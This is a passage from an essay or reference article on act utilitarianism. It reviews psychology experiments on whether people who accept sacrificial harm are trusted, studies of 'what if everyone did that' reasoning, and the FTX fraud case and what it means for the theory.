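Most people reject pushing the man, so the experiments might show only that people trust those who share their opinions. Everett and his colleagues did not think this was the explanation, because participants who would have pushed him showed no consistent preference for partners who agreed with them. But only about 40 of the 144 people in the real-money study were in this group, too few to reveal a modest preference.

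Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, tested this with 930 people, who each played nine trust games. In their dilemma, a doctor at a military hospital can divert leaking gas from a room of patients to a single soldier. They wrote 32 versions, varying details such as the number of patients and whether the gas would kill or only cause severe pain. Participants were asked for their own answer each time.

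People who would divert the gas sent about 2.7 more of their 10 credits to partners who agreed with them than to partners who disagreed, and people who would not divert it sent about 1.5 more. Everything else mattered much less, although partners who would divert the gas seemed somewhat more trustworthy when there were more patients. Most participants favoured diverting it, so on average they trusted the "utilitarians" more.

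The researchers excluded 470 people, mostly for failing a question that may have been confusing, but including them made little difference. A more serious limitation is that the main study used a single case. In a pilot study of 272 people, however, the same pattern appeared in the footbridge case and in a case about flooding a small town to save a larger one.

If Bostyn and colleagues are right, an act utilitarian loses trust mainly by holding a minority view. This would matter among people who disagree with her, but less in the society Hodgson imagined, where everyone is an act utilitarian. The participants in these games, though, were ordinary people who already had expectations about one another. Agreement may not fully explain trust, however. In 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett reported that people trusted moral advisers, human or AI, less when the advice rested on utilitarian principles.

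### Whether the distrust is deserved

Everett and his colleagues measured how trustworthy people seem, and they pointed out that their results did not show who really was trustworthy. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, measured both perceived and actual trustworthiness. In their first study, 240 people played a trust game in which the first player either sent 20 cents, which became 60, or kept it. By figures corrected in 2019, first players sent 69.2% of the available money when their partner had rejected the sacrifice in the trapdoor case and 57.7% when the partner had accepted it. This is nearly the same gap as in Everett's trapdoor study. But the partners who had rejected the sacrifice did not give back more. The researchers also tested altruism with a game in which one player decides how much of a sum to give away.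 People again expected more from those who had rejected the sacrifice, but those players did not give more.

Bostyn and Roets found in 2017 that people who rejected the sacrifice contributed more to the common pot in the public goods game than those who accepted it, but returned no more in the trust game.

Other evidence is less favourable to people who accept the sacrifice. Everett and his colleagues cite studies in which such people scored higher on antisocial traits and were less averse to harming others when no greater good was at stake. They also cite evidence that these people are no more impartial than anyone else. Someone who would push the man off the bridge may therefore simply mind killing less, which would make her a poor stand-in for an act utilitarian, who is supposed to care equally about everyone.

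A person's answer to a trolley problem may not predict how that person would make other choices. The economist Roland Bénabou and his co-authors reported in 2024 on six games that set good results against the means of achieving them. Between 20% and 44% of choices went against the better result, but people did not fall into stable types. Their answers in a trolley case predicted none of their other choices between ends and means, and their generosity in six further tasks was unrelated to these choices.

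Bostyn's 2018 study of nearly 300 people, described in BPS's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*, tested a real decision. Some participants believed that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, and that pressing a button would send it to one other mouse instead. No mouse was shocked. About 84% of these participants pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined the situation said they would. People's answers to the usual hypothetical dilemmas did not predict who would press it.

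These results weaken the claim that people who judge by consequences behave worse, at least in small games with strangers. They don't refute it, because none of these experiments tracked whether convinced act utilitarians kept their promises over several years. A tendency to break promises when nobody will find out would hardly show up in a single anonymous game.

### Harming some and helping everyone

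Utilitarians hold that it can be right to harm one person to benefit others, and that a stranger's well-being counts as much as a friend's. Psychologists call these ideas instrumental harm and impartial beneficence. *The costs of being consequentialist* (Everett et al., 2018) compared them in four studies with 2,086 participants. People clearly preferred partners who rejected instrumental harm, rated them more trustworthy and entrusted them with more money. The preference against impartial helpers was weaker and depended on the relationship. People did not want a friend or spouse who would put strangers first, but they didn't mind it in a political leader.

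*Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (Everett et al., 2021) extended the comparison to 23,929 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read about leaders who took different sides on real disputes, including whether doctors should give scarce ventilators to younger patients first (instrumental harm) and whether a country should send medicine wherever it was most needed (impartial help) or keep it for its own citizens. Some participants rated their trust in the leaders, and some voted for the one who would handle a group's donation to charity and could keep part of it. On both measures, leaders who endorsed instrumental harm were trusted less, and leaders who endorsed impartial help were trusted more.

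People don't distrust a conclusion just because it is utilitarian. An act utilitarian politician may gain trust by treating everyone's interests equally and lose it by accepting harm to some for the sake of others. This matters for her own calculations, since public trust affects whether a policy works.

### "What if everyone did that?"

Smart thought it irrational to be guided by Harrod's test, which asks what would happen if everyone did the same. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), Sydney Levine and colleagues studied whether people use such a test. In their main example, an angler considers using a powerful new hook. If a few people used it, the fish would survive, but if many did, the lake would be empty. They varied how many other anglers would like to use the hook.

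People judged the angler more harshly when many others wanted to use the hook, although his own use of it did no harm in any version. They seem to have imagined what would happen if everyone who wanted to use it felt free to. A mathematical model based on this idea predicted their judgements better than models based on the act's own results or on an existing rule. Children answered in a similar pattern.

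The finding helps explain why no one in particular has a duty to farm, a puzzle Ewing discussed. If people count only those who want to do the same thing, a person is free to leave farming because enough others want to stay. The finding also suggests that Ewing was right about how people object to the man who stays at home in wartime.

An act utilitarian can accept these findings as psychology. Mill treated the question "What if everyone did that?" as evidence about the effects of single acts, and the habit of asking it may stop people who underestimate their own influence from overfishing a lake. Smart would still say that one extra hook does no harm. The experiment shows that people disagree with him, which may be because they care about fairness or because they have learned a useful shortcut.

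### The FTX fraud

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its co-founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had described himself as a utilitarian and was a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, so critics soon used the case to argue against utilitarianism.

At Sam Bankman-Fried's trial in October 2023, the evidence about his moral views came from Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda Research, the trading firm he founded, and had dated him. She testified that he thought attempts to justify rules like "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism did not work, and that the only moral rule that mattered to him was to do whatever would maximise utility. She said that being around this view had gradually made her more willing to lie and to take customers' money. Ellison had pleaded guilty and was co-operating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence. Her account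 is one witness's report of private conversations, and the jury did not have to decide whether it was accurate.

The jury found that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers and investors of billions of dollars. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders. Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly committed perjury, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison. On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction, holding that he had reassured customers while moving billions for his own use and falsifying records to hide it. He spent the money on real estate, political contributions and investments.

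The appeals court also upheld an $11 billion forfeiture order against Sam Bankman-Fried. His claim that he could have repaid FTX's customers did not change the outcome (Law360, *2nd Circ. Backs Bankman-Fried's 25-Year Fraud Conviction*). He applied for a presidential pardon that same week (ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case*, 2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing among other things that his "crushing fine" is unconstitutional (Law360, *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*).

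Utilitarians replied that the fraud was wrong by their own standard. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism who had known Bankman-Fried for years, wrote after the collapse that the movement had always stressed honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints. Richard Y. Chappell argued that people who break useful rules whenever their own calculations favour it are applying utilitarianism badly, because such reasoning predictably does harm. According to Ellison, Bankman-Fried had considered and rejected the standard advice that act utilitarians should usually follow rules.

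A fraud can seem right under a standard by which it is actually wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that secretly using customers' money would do 100 units of good and that its discovery would do 500 units of harm.

| Chance of discovery | Expected value of the fraud |
|---|---|
| 10%, as the person estimates | 100 − 50 = +50 |
| 50%, as the evidence supports | 100 − 250 = −150 |

Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried regretted making a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught. If so, the bet was wrong under the expected-value form of act utilitarianism, even though the bankruptcy estate later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts were worth in dollars at the time of the collapse. But the utilitarians' reply is limited, because if the chance of discovery had been 10% and the table's figures included every other harm, the fraud would have been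 right under that theory, though a rule consequentialist would still have condemned it.

A single case can't show that believing in act utilitarianism makes fraud more likely. Many people commit fraud without holding any moral theory, and Bankman-Fried may have wanted money and influence for ordinary reasons and found the theory convenient. Researchers would have to compare many people who hold the theory with similar people who don't. If Ellison's testimony is accurate, the case illustrates a danger that Sidgwick and Hare both saw, that people may accept the utilitarian standard and drop the rules meant to go with it. That is a reason to teach the theory carefully, but it counts directly against the theory's truth only if a correct morality must be safe to teach.
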